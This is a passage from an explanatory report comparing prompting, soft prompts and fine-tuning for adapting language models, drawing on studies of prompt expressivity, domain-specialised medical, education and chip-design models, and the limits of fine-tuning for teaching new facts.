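Another way was a soft prompt. A network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A soft prompt uses learned vectors instead of the vectors for real tokens. Training adjusts these vectors the same way fine-tuning adjusts weights, while the network's weights stay fixed. Six learned vectors were enough for both networks to reach the optimum on the single coin. Two kinds of learned prefix that were more restricted did not reach it. Most of the methods that trained weights also did very well.

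On the bag of two coins, no prefix of any kind reached the optimum. The soft prompt did better than no adaptation, but it still fell short when lengthened from 6 vectors to 25. Training all the weights reached the optimum, as did LoRA, which the team tried only on the transformer. On the LSTM, training certain layers at the network's input and output was enough.

The Bayesian account covers only real tokens, so the soft prompt's success on the single coin doesn't follow from it. Learned vectors can put a network into internal states that no sequence of tosses would produce. They even made an untrained transformer's predictions nearly optimal, although those predictions got much worse beyond the 50 tosses used for tuning. They had very little effect on an untrained LSTM.

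Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, compared tokens with learned vectors as prompts for Llama 7B, a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Trying each token as a one-token prompt produced 24,426 different continuations. By varying a single learned vector, they found 46,812 different ten-token continuations, and their search wasn't exhaustive. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) inserts learned vectors at every layer of the network. It ranks three methods by how much they can make a model do: learned vectors at every layer, then learned vectors at the input alone, then real words. But people can't easily read a learned vector, so nobody at the travel company could check one for a missing visa rule. The company would also need a model whose provider accepts vectors as well as text.

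### Proved limits for transformers

How much a prompt can do depends on the transformer it is given to. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that there is a transformer that can approximate any function whose output doesn't change too abruptly with its input, given the right soft prompt. The proof divides the possible inputs and outputs into a fine grid, which leaves only a finite number of functions. The transformer is built to contain all of them, and the prompt selects which one it computes.

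Real transformers are pretrained and have no such catalogue. For a given one-layer transformer, under mild conditions, Wang and colleagues showed how to construct a dataset of two examples that no prompt of any length can fit. The examples end in the same token but need different outputs there. A prompt can affect that token only by adding a vector to what the layer computes, and this vector points in the same direction in both examples, but the dataset requires corrections in incompatible directions. In a test on three such datasets, lengthening the soft prompt stopped reducing the error after a certain point, while fine-tuning and a small LoRA adapter reduced it almost to zero. The result for deeper transformers is weaker and applies only under restrictions on the size of the prompt's vectors.

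Petrov and colleagues trace the difficulty to the attention layers. Each head divides its attention, totaling 100%, among the tokens available to it. Suppose one head gives "Vietnam" 60%, "visa" 30% and the remaining words 10%. If a prefix takes half of the total, the shares fall to 30%, 15% and 5%, but "Vietnam" still gets twice as much as "visa". Fine-tuning can reverse that order, which a prefix can't do. This limit on prefixes holds exactly only in the first layer, because the prefix alters the inputs to later layers.

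They then trained tiny transformers on tasks of their own choosing, so they knew exactly what each one had learned:

| What the model had learned | New target | Learned prefix | Weight training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting digits in ascending order | Sorting in descending order | 0% | 85% (all weights) |
| Four tasks, with no sign of which one is wanted | Any one of the four | 90–98% | High |
| The same four tasks | Sorting in ascending order, then adding 1 | 93% | Not reported |
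| The same four tasks | Counting how often each digit occurs | 0–1% | 92% (LoRA) |

The four tasks were sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding 1 and adding 2. A prefix could make the model do one of these or combine two, but it couldn't make the model count. The LoRA adapter that learned to count had exactly as many trained parameters as a prefix that failed, so the prefix's small size can't explain the failure.

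*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes how far the attention argument explains results in large models. In its experiments, prefixes changed attention patterns considerably but still performed badly, which suggests another cause. Petrov and colleagues leave open how far their findings apply to large pretrained models.

The newest proofs concern prompts made of real words, the kind most companies write. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that finding the best prompt of reasonable length for a set of examples is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can solve every case quickly. A prompt optimiser, a program that automatically searches for a better-scoring prompt, can still find a good one, but without a guarantee that it is the best.

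Yu and colleagues also prove that a prompt much shorter than the answer has little effect on the model's average loss over that answer, because its influence fades as the answer grows. A prompt vastly longer than the question and answer can drown out the question, so that different questions of the same length get the same answer. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the prompt's length in proportion to the answer's, but theorems about extreme lengths give limited support for that advice. The proofs give no threshold for any model in use, and even a short prompt can have a large effect on a long answer. For example, one sentence asking for replies in Portuguese can change every word of a long itinerary.

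They also calculate how many test examples are enough to guarantee that a prompt's success will carry over to new requests, a number that grows in proportion to the prompt's length. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, their formula gives about 945,000 examples to be 95% sure that the measured success rate is within ten percentage points of the true one. The number is so large because the guarantee has to hold even for the luckiest of all possible prompts. A company that writes a prompt first and then tests it on fresh requests needs far fewer examples, but one that tries thousands of wordings on the same 50 requests should distrust the best wording's score.

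### Does fine-tuning elicit or teach?

Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts bring out skills a model already has. Many researchers think that most fine-tuning does the same. If they are right, a company considering training should often be able to get the same result from a prompt or a few examples.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues for a strong version of this view, that no amount of post-training can bring out an ability the model didn't acquire in pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) collects three arguments for the view. Fine-tuning can work with very little data. In one well-known case, 1,000 examples were enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions well. Fine-tuning can also work by changing very few weights, and sometimes a careful prompt is enough without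 any training. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving with far more fine-tuning, which is hard to explain if the model already had the ability after pretraining.

To compare these arguments, Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure an adaptation by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score when it has access to the model's weights. The program can include a prompt, a set of training examples or a LoRA adapter. Nobody can compute the shortest length, but any program that reaches the score sets an upper limit on it. Their tasks covered mathematics, translation and following instructions, and for some of them 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. But getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained could take megabytes or even gigabytes. Pretraining had made strong performance possible, but post-training allowed far shorter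 programs to reach the same scores.

The small size of an adaptation doesn't prove that it only elicited a skill the model already had. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. So few weights probably couldn't hold a complicated new skill, but they might hold a simple one. Petrov and colleagues taught a tiny model to count with a small adapter.

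Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much useful information training adds. For each training example, they take the model's loss just before it trains on that example and subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples. The sum of these differences is the excess description length:

EDL = Σᵢ (loss on example i before training on it − final loss on new examples)

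Suppose two models both start with a loss of 2 bits per example and end at 0.1 after 1,000 examples. One drops to 0.1 after the first example, so its total loss above that final level is 1.9 bits. This suggests that the model already had the skill and only needed to find out which skill to use. The other improves steadily, and its total is about 950 bits, as expected if it were learning something new. If the labels are random, the total stays near zero however much the model memorises, because nothing it learned helps with new examples.

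The measure has two limitations. Part of the early drop may come from learning the format of the answers, so Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the answer. The total also depends on the training settings. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to several families of models and finds that eliciting takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. Its controlled experiments link the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge, so its findings are stronger evidence than the size of an adapter alone.

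Another test gives the original model many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, 500 attempts have a 99% chance of including at least one success. Fine-tuning that only made existing solutions more likely would lose its advantage as the number of attempts grew. In *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026), the fine-tuned model stayed well ahead of the original up to very large numbers of attempts, which is evidence that fine-tuning taught it new abilities. However, the test can't distinguish an ability that is missing from one that appears once in a million attempts.

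Studies of reinforcement learning disagree too. *Capsule Lens* (2026) lists some work that finds reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, or even narrows what a model can solve, and other work in which long training led to new abilities. These findings may be compatible, since the base model and the length of training could both affect the outcome. Changing weights can teach a model something new, as when Petrov and colleagues' sorting model learned to sort in reverse order. It is unclear how often this happens when people fine-tune large models, a question that experiments on teaching facts from documents also address.

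### When is a task new?

All of this theory depends on knowing what the model learned in pretraining, and nobody has a full list of that for a large model. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what counts as substantially new to a model of that size. Even in their coin example, pretraining need not have included a coin with exactly a 20% chance of heads, because the predictor had learned a rule that covers it.

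Even a complete record of the training text would not settle whether a prompt is enough or the model needs new weights. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied small language models with 14 million to 410 million weights, ten of each size that differed only in their random starting point. It cites earlier work in which models of the same size either solved a task reliably or failed it completely, depending on that starting point. Larger models succeeded more often.

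The travel company can give the model new information without giving it a new task. The model has never seen this week's catalogue, but it has surely had practice in choosing from a list, so the prompt only has to supply the catalogue. A prompt may also be enough for the company's own method of ranking hotels if someone can write it down as a formula. If the ranking depends on the judgement of experienced agents who can't explain it, the company may have to provide examples. The theory can't predict whether a few examples in the prompt will be enough or whether the company will need to train the model on thousands.

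Trying prompts only partly shows whether a task needs new weights. Petrov and colleagues suggest that if even a learned prefix fails, the model probably lacks one of the skills the task requires. A failed instruction is much weaker evidence, because the best wording is so hard to find. A company that has tried twenty wordings without success still doesn't know whether the task needs new weights or different wording.

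## Experiments that compare trained models with prompted ones

A company that can't tell from theory whether its task needs fine-tuning can train a model and compare it with a prompted one. The result depends heavily on how the company sets up the comparison. For example, when researchers compared general models with specialised medical ones on equal terms, most of the specialised models' reported advantage disappeared.

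### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose the travel company trains a model on 5,000 old chats and wants to know whether the training was worth the effort. It should compare the trained model with the same base model before training, since a different model may do better or worse because of its size, its age or its developer's earlier work. It should look for good instructions for each model separately, because wording that suits one may not suit the other. It should then test both models on requests that it did not use for training or for choosing prompts, and check whether the difference is larger than chance would often produce.

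The check for luck matters most when the test is small. Suppose that, in a test of 100 requests, only the trained model succeeds on 13, only the base model succeeds on 7, and the two get the same result on the other 80. The trained model is then six points ahead. To see how much of this lead could be luck, the company can draw 100 requests at random from the same set, allowing repeats, recalculate the difference, and repeat this thousands of times. Statisticians call this bootstrapping. The middle 95% of the results would run from about −3 to +15 points, so the base model could easily be just as good. With 1,273 requests and the same proportions, the range would be about +4 to +8 points, which would be convincing evidence that the trained model is better.

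In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) applied these rules to ten medical language models. Developers had made these models by further training general models, mostly on research articles from PubMed, a public database of medical research. Six of nine earlier releases of medical models included a comparison with the base model, but none included a test of whether the results could be due to chance.

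### Ten medical models against their own base models

The ten medical models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and were adapted from general models such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. Jeong and colleagues used 22 sets of text questions, eight of them about real clinical notes. For prompts with three examples, they tried all 110 combinations of 11 question formats and 10 choices of examples on up to 500 practice questions, and kept the best combination for each model. They then tested the models on separate questions. They counted a medical model as better only if the bootstrap confidence interval for its advantage was entirely above zero.

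| Test | Medical model won | Tie | Medical model lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions, no examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Knowledge questions, three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, no examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Knowledge questions, after fine-tuning both models on them | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes, after fine-tuning both models on them | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

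The worst result, on clinical notes with three examples, comes from only 30 comparisons. Most full-length notes were too long to fit in the prompt alongside examples, so the researchers used three datasets that mostly contain short extracts. The results on knowledge questions come from about three times as many comparisons and also favour the base models.

Some of the losses had little to do with medical knowledge. When the researchers forced every model to pick one of the answer letters, the medical models' losses on knowledge questions fell from 34.8% to 14.6% and their wins rose from 9.0% to 16.9%, in tests where the prompt gave no examples. In the same kind of test on clinical notes, a small model called BioMedGPT had lost every comparison, often because it refused to answer or wrote something irrelevant, but it won half of them once it had to pick a letter. The extra training may have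 made such models worse at answering in the required form without making them less knowledgeable.

The form of the answers also explains some of the wins. Without examples in the prompt, two medical models won 75.0% and 87.5% of their comparisons on clinical notes and lost none. Both were built from a version of Llama 2 that had not been trained to follow instructions, and their own training data included conversations. Once the prompt contained three examples of the expected answer, Clinical-Camel, which had won 87.5%, won none of its comparisons, while the other model still won two of its three.

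Jeong and colleagues then repeated the tests with two common shortcuts. They gave both models the prompt that worked best for the medical model, and they counted any higher score as a win. On knowledge questions without examples, the medical models' share of wins rose from 9.0% to 74.2%.

Using one model's preferred prompts for both models can mislead even with a statistical test, and so can dropping the test alone. With the test still in place, giving both models Clinical-Camel's preferred prompts changed its results on knowledge questions from no wins and 36.4% losses to 54.5% wins and no losses. On one of those datasets, the two models' best formats differed mainly in punctuation. Clinical-Camel did best with asterisks around the word "Question" and an equals sign after it, while its base model did best with hash marks and a colon. A person reading the two prompts would have no reason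 to expect either to favour one model. Dropping the statistical test eliminates ties, so two equally good models would each appear to win about half the time.

The last two rows of the table show results after the researchers used LoRA to fine-tune both models in each pair on each dataset's training questions. The medical models then scored an average of 1.6 percentage points higher than their counterparts on knowledge questions. On clinical notes the two nearly always tied, and both kinds of model did well. Training on the task itself therefore worked, while earlier training on medical articles added almost nothing. A company should distinguish between these two kinds of training when it reads that a specialised model has failed.

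These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are out of date. The tests also used only questions with fixed answers. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that medical training might help more with open-ended work, such as writing instructions for a patient leaving hospital.

### Specialised models in 2026

Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, tested open-ended medical writing by asking models to write the conclusions of 81 published meta-analyses, which are studies that combine the results of earlier studies. They compared Gemma, a general model with 27 billion parameters, with MedGemma, its medical version. Three other language models scored each conclusion from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the published one.

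| What the model received | Gemma | MedGemma | MedGemma's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The title, with an immediate answer | 1.60 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| The title, with reasoning through sub-questions | 1.77 | 2.17 | 0.40 |
| Five retrieved abstracts per sub-question | 2.37 | 2.68 | 0.31 |
| Ten retrieved abstracts per sub-question | 2.31 | 2.46 | 0.15 |
| The abstracts of all the source studies | 2.58 | 2.72 | 0.14 |

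Gemma scored 0.81 higher when given all the source abstracts than when it reasoned from the title, about twice the gain from medical training. MedGemma's advantage over Gemma shrank from 0.40 to 0.14 when both models had all these abstracts, but much of it remained when they had only five per sub-question. Most of these averages have a margin of error of about 0.2, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

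The design also favours documents, because Ha and colleagues kept only meta-analyses whose conclusions another model had judged possible to infer from the abstracts. Medical training might matter more where the documents leave gaps. It did not help, however, when the researchers reversed the claims in the abstracts. Both models then scored about 1.0, well below their scores with the title alone.

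In a second medical experiment, the general model did better on one of two tests. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical text. In the first test, the models chose the definition of a term in a patient's record from five options. The general model got 76.1% right and the medical one 74.1%, a difference too small to show which is better. In the second, they judged whether a term in a record was jargon that a layperson would probably not understand. The general model got 58.8% right and the medical one 53.1%, while guessing would get 50%.

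The medical model labeled terms as jargon too often. It got 368 questions wrong that the general model got right, and in 367 of them it had labeled an ordinary term as jargon. It was also overconfident. Keng and Sun closed the gap between the two models by reducing the influence of a few internal parts of the network, so fine-tuning seems to have changed the medical model's tendency to answer "jargon" more than its knowledge of the words.

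The labels are questionable, though. Experts had marked all the "ordinary" terms as hard for patients, and Keng and Sun automatically reclassified a term as ordinary if its medical definition closely resembled an everyday definition in Wiktionary. Some of the medical model's 367 errors may therefore be defensible. Keng and Sun, like Ha and colleagues, compared only one pair of models.

*ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a comparison in education, used much stronger general models. It tested seven, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, alongside two models that developers had specialised for education. On practical teaching, such as explaining a concept or guiding a pupil through a problem, the specialised models scored 87.5 and 87.3, while the general models ranged from 79.2 to 94.6. On a test of broader educational judgement, the specialised models scored 65.9 and 65.2, below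 all seven general models.

According to Jiang and colleagues, general models had matched or passed the specialised models' education scores within months of their release, through ordinary updates alone. This is an observation about the field, and the researchers didn't track scores over time. They also didn't test the base model behind the specialised ones, so education training may have improved that model considerably and still left it behind newer competitors. The practical teaching test had only 45 items per model, and on many of the judgement questions all nine models preferred the same "wrong" option, which could mean some reference answers are debatable.

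One comparison in the study is closer to a matched pair, because the second education model is a version of the first with extra safety training. It scored higher than the original on safety (87.6 compared with 78.0) but lower on general ability (68.0 compared with 74.2), and their teaching scores were almost identical. The extra training apparently improved safety but reduced general ability somewhat.

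### Where training clearly won

Training helped most when a small model practised the kind of task it would later do. Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, studied models that choose from a list of options, such as which department should receive a customer's message. In one of their tests, Banking77, the model sorts messages from bank customers into 77 types of request.

A Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters got 22.2% right before fine-tuning and 60.5% afterwards. One with 4 billion parameters rose only from 69.0% to 75.2%. The training data included questions about customers' intentions, so it closely resembled the test. Even so, the small model was less accurate after training than the larger Qwen model was before it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a far larger model, got 86.0% with a prompt alone. A company would therefore train the small model mainly because it is cheap and fast.

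Sometimes a company has no choice of a larger model, for instance when the assistant must run on a customer's phone. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, compared retrieval with training for a 3-billion-parameter model on seven personalisation tasks. Retrieval placed four of the user's most relevant past records in the prompt. For training, the researchers made one LoRA adapter per task from other people's records, so it could learn how to do the task but nothing about the user. Accuracy on the four classification tasks was as follows:

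| Task | Base model | With retrieval | With adapter | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging movies | 13.6% | 27.8% | 46.8% | 54.7% |
| Sorting news articles | 25.6% | 54.2% | 64.6% | 74.1% |
| Predicting a user's product rating | 43.7% | 64.8% | 71.2% | 78.4% |
| Picking which of two papers a user cited | 50.0% | 54.9% | 53.6% | 71.6% |

The adapter also beat retrieval on the three writing tasks, where the score measured how many words the model's text shared with what the user had written. Combining the adapter with retrieval did best on all seven tasks. The answer in the citation task depends on the user's earlier work. The adapter alone did little better than guessing because it had no access to that information, and the base model apparently couldn't make much use of it when retrieval supplied it.

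Geyko and colleagues then trained a second adapter on each user's own history. It helped substantially only with movie tags, where accuracy over all requests rose from 36.1% to 48.8%. An adapter trained on a different user's history added only 1.2 points, so most of the gain came from training on the user's own records. In a repeat of the experiment on a phone, the eight users with at least 100 past records gained 17 points on average, while groups of users with shorter histories gained between 0 and 4. The comparison with retrieval varied the training and the records in the prompt, but not the wording of the instructions, and a better description of the tagging task might have closed part of the gap.

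Training on a much larger scale also helped with professional fitness exams. In *Enhancing Fitness Intelligence through Domain-Specific LLM Post-Training*, Zhao, Yang and Jiang (2026) continued pretraining Qwen3 models on 30 billion tokens of fitness and general text, then fine-tuned them on worked examples and finished with reinforcement fine-tuning. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 51.59 to 56.79 on an exam for exercise physiologists and from 69.64 to 78.51 on one for strength coaches. These are gains of 5.2 and 8.9 points, which the paper reports as improvements of 10.09% and 12.73% relative to the starting scores.

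Without the continued pretraining, the final model scored 2.7 points lower on the first exam and 3.2 points lower on the second, so the later stages could not replace that pretraining. The result also differs from Jeong and colleagues' finding on clinical notes. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned both the original and the fitness model on individual exam subjects, the fitness model still scored 3 to 11 points higher in all six subjects they tried.

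The exams were close to the training material, which included the exercise guidelines of the American College of Sports Medicine, the organization that also sets the first exam. An exam is meant to reward studying its guidelines, but a high score is weaker evidence of the ability to coach an actual client. Zhao and colleagues averaged five runs but report no test of whether the differences could be due to chance.

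Newer general models came close to the 32-billion-parameter fitness model without any fitness training. On the first exam, the fitness model scored 76.35 and Qwen3.5-Flash scored 75.05. On the second, the fitness model scored 83.68 and Doubao-Seed-2-Lite scored 82.64.

### How training changes the effect of a prompt

Companies usually keep prompting a model after fine-tuning it, but a prompt can affect the trained model differently from the original. In the phone experiment, training and retrieval each added something the other lacked. In other experiments, training made part of the prompt redundant or even harmful.

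In *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation*, Nowak, Figge and Häussler (2025) had models judge how innovative app updates were and how original the ideas in product reviews were. Fine-tuning on experts' judgements gave the best results and evened out the differences between models. Putting a few examples in the prompt helped slightly if a model had not been fine-tuned and hardly at all if it had. Nowak and colleagues warn that such examples may bias the judgements toward cases that resemble them. Models without fine-tuning also did well, but their instructions were carefully developed with experts, who helped define the criteria.

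Collini, Hennessee and colleagues (2026), in *VeriInteresting*, found a much more damaging interaction when models wrote Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They tested 18 models with 10 kinds of prompt on two benchmarks, one that checks designs by simulation and another, VeriThoughts, that checks whether a design is logically equivalent to a correct one. The table gives the VeriThoughts results for four models with 7 billion parameters. Each figure shows how many percentage points a prompt raised or lowered the chance that at least one of ten attempts is correct, compared with the benchmark's plain prompt.

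| Change to the prompt | Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5-Coder | VeriReason | VeriThoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a structured answer | +3.7 | +2.3 | +2.2 | −16.6 |
| Ask for a structured answer with reasoning | +4.7 | +6.5 | +6.2 | −27.8 |
| Have the model clarify the specification first | +3.7 | +7.6 | −38.3 | −25.3 |
| Have it clarify the specification, with reasoning | 0.0 | +3.4 | +2.8 | −39.4 |

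The two Qwen models are general-purpose or trained for code, while VeriReason and the VeriThoughts model (which shares its name with the benchmark) have further training in Verilog. Every change either helped the Qwen models or had no effect on them, but badly hurt the VeriThoughts model. Collini and colleagues attribute the drop to training examples with a rigid format, which left the model good at turning a specification straight into code and poor at anything else. They describe VeriReason as more robust, and it mostly was, but one kind of prompt lowered its score by 38 points.

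Such a drop can occur even when the chip designs are no worse. When GPT-5 mini had to clarify the specification first, it lost points because it added an unrequested test program that made the automatic check fail. Its results returned to normal after the researchers removed the extra code. A company that fine-tunes a model on chats with one fixed system prompt should still retest the model before rewriting that prompt.

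Narrow training can also change how a model handles other tasks. Li and Wagle trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model only on recognising customers' intentions, then tested it on a broader benchmark of 231 decisions, which included yes-or-no checks and graded scores. Its accuracy fell from 81.4% to 74.9%, while its Banking77 score rose by 7.7 points. After training, the model answered yes too often and chose a fallback option less often.

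When Li and Wagle added reasoning problems and long documents to the training data, accuracy on the broader benchmark was 80.1%. With the same mixture and LoRA, it reached 84.0%, only six more correct answers than the untrained model gave. They conclude that the variety of the data matters more than the amount. However, the narrow training ran for 2,984 steps and the mixed training for 375, so the longer training may account for part of the harm from the narrow data.

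They also included a penalty for moving away from the base model, similar to the one developers use in reinforcement learning. Removing it barely changed the benchmark scores, but in ordinary text generation, the fully fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model then added unwanted text after its answer in 69 of the 231 cases. It never did so with the penalty at full strength. A company that tests only whether the model chooses the right option could miss a fault that breaks its software.

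### What separates the wins from the failures

In the fitness results, larger models gained more from training. Scores on the exercise physiology exam rose by 5.1 points for a 4-billion-parameter model, 5.2 at 8 billion, 5.9 at 14 billion and 6.5 at 32 billion. The routing results suggest the opposite, that small models gain most. How much a model gets wrong before training seems to matter more than its size. Before training, the larger routing model could already sort most bank messages, whereas even the largest of these four Qwen models missed about 30% of the exam.

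A company that can choose its base model may do better with a larger untrained model than with a smaller trained one. On the same exam, the untrained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 69.85, while the trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 56.79. On the strength coaches' exam, the two were nearly level, at 78.20 and 78.51. Letting a model reason for longer is another alternative to training. The untrained 4-billion-parameter routing model scored 94.8% on the broader benchmark when it could write up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning before answering. The best trained version, which answered immediately, scored 84.0%. But the extra tokens make every request slower and more expensive.

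Training data that closely matches the eventual task helps a great deal. PubMed articles are about medicine but look quite different from a doctor's hurried notes, which may explain why training on them helped so little with questions about notes. The match also mattered in the chip experiments, where VeriReason's training had rewarded passing simulated tests. The small VeriReason model did substantially better than its base model with the best prompt on the benchmark that uses simulation, but the VeriReason models had little advantage over their well-prompted base models on the VeriThoughts benchmark.

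The choice also depends on what the model lacks. A few examples in the prompt can often supply a missing answer format, as they apparently did for Clinical-Camel's base model. Documents can supply missing facts, as in MedMeta. A modest amount of fine-tuning is less suited to adding facts. In the routing study, training barely changed the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on general trivia, and Li and Wagle conclude that training can't add knowledge the model never had. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that this conclusion has limits, since continued pretraining alone added 2.2 points on one exam and 2.5 on the other. But it took a corpus of 30 billion tokens, which few companies could assemble.

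Specialised training also adds less when the subject is already common in public text. Jeong and colleagues note that popular pretraining datasets include PubMed, so the general models may already have been trained on much of the same text as the medical ones. After task training, medical models built on Llama 3 also tended to win less often than those built on the older Llama 2. Chip designs, by contrast, are mostly kept secret by the companies that own them. Collini and colleagues think that production work in that field still requires fine-tuning, although this secrecy makes training data hard to obtain.

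Rarity can matter within a single task as well. Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, compared two small models that classify terrorist attacks from written summaries. One was pretrained mostly on texts about conflict, and the other was a general model. Meher fine-tuned the general model on 170,623 incidents from before 2017 and tested both models on 37,709 later ones. The conflict model classified 79.34% correctly, and the general model 75.46%. They were almost equal on bombings and kidnappings, and differed most on rarer types of attack, namely hijackings, hostage situations with barricades, and unarmed assaults.

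Meher attributes nearly all of the gap to these rare types, but they make up only 1.7% of the test labels. Even if the general model had missed all of them and the specialist none, that would explain less than half of the gap of nearly four points. The rest must come from other errors, such as labelling common attacks as rare ones, or from smaller differences on the common types.

Neither model was reliable on the rare types. The training data included only 613 hijackings, and making each one count 136 times as much as a bombing during training did not solve the problem. Meher recommends that people check such cases. A travel company might have a similar problem with customers who lose a passport on the day of a flight. A test of 1,000 chats might include only one such case, so the company would have to collect more and score them separately to find out whether training had helped.

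## Experiments on what training fails to teach and what it damages

A travel company might train its assistant on descriptions of the hotels it sells, hoping the model will know them as well as an experienced agent does. Experiments with invented facts suggest that a model can learn such sentences and still miss their simple consequences. Training on new material can also weaken abilities the model already had, such as recalling facts, following instructions and refusing dangerous requests.

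### Facts that work in only one direction

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash new information either by fine-tuning it on a set of documents or by putting the same documents in its prompt. They used fictional people or replaced the important words with nonsense so that the model couldn't answer from what it had learned in pretraining.

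One dataset, taken from earlier research, described fictional celebrities. For some, the name always came before the description, as in a sentence saying that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. In the test, the model was given a description, and its answer was whichever of four names it rated most likely. It was almost always right when the documents were in its prompt. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was near zero, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The training data also described other celebrities in both orders, and the model always preferred their names because it had been trained to produce them after a description.

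The loss function explains this failure. Training on "Daphne Barrington directed the film" makes the film more likely after the name, but does not train the model to produce the name after the film. When the sentence is in the prompt instead, the model can use all of it while answering.

The nonsense datasets gave less extreme results. One contained 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten training examples, and the test asked how glon compare with femp. Another contained 69 syllogisms. After learning that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, the model had to pick "all troff are yomp" from six possible statements. Prompting beat fine-tuning on both datasets, by a wide margin on the syllogisms and a smaller one on the comparisons. Nonsense words may interfere with reasoning over a long prompt. In a preliminary test, the prompted model did worse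 on the celebrities when the researchers replaced their names with nonsense.

A richer dataset contained real knowledge about 110 kinds of animals and objects in 2,200 short documents, but replaced their names with made-up words, such as "gruds" for dogs and "abmes" for mammals. On this dataset, fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals, perhaps because the model could also work out the answer from related facts. Both methods had trouble with categories about which the documents stated only one fact.

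Lampinen and colleagues found a fix that uses the model's ability to work with information in a prompt. Before fine-tuning, they had a model rephrase and reverse each sentence, then work out what each document implied in combination with the others. With this text added to the training data, the fine-tuned model scored close to the prompted model on the celebrity test and better than it on many of the other tests. For the travel company, this would mean training on both "The Miramar has a children's pool" and "Hotels with a children's pool include the Miramar". The main experiments used only one model, but other researchers have seen the reversal failure in several.

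In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) changed the training task instead. Before each full sentence, they placed a copy with some words hidden, so the model practised working out the missing words. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model reached 45.0% on the celebrity reversals, compared with almost nothing after ordinary training. When they never hid the name that the test would ask for, accuracy went back to 0%. Inside the network, a fact and its reverse remained far apart, as if the model had stored two separate facts. The analysis could have missed a more complicated link between them, but a company would be wise to include training examples for each way a customer might ask.

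For a more practical comparison, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used real news in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. They collected about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after their Qwen2.5 model's training data ended. Some test questions were indirect, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

| How the model got the information | Every detail right | Indirect questions right |
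|---|---|---|
| It did not | 0% | 0% |
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers about them | 80% | 80% |
| The correct article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

Supervised fine-tuning can therefore teach facts, but here it took a set of questions and answers about five times as long as the articles. The prompted model had an unrealistic advantage because the software always supplied the right article. Even so, a company whose catalogue changes every week would have to write new questions and train on them every week to get a result that decent retrieval might match.

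### New facts can displace old ones

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether learning unfamiliar facts makes a model worse at recalling familiar ones. They first asked a version of Google's PaLM 2 each trivia question many times, varying the examples in the prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, which was the case for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

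The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, the unknown facts did almost no harm, mainly because the model had learned few of them. With further training, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model now answers correctly, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half of the training facts are unknown, the formula gives 40.6% once the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% once it has learned everything. The damage was much worse when the training set contained only unknown facts. In that case, accuracy on questions the original model had reliably answered fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% at the end of training.

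Gekhman and colleagues recommend stopping training early or removing the unknown facts. A company shouldn't keep only the easiest examples, though, because training on facts the model sometimes got right led to 43.6% accuracy overall, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right.

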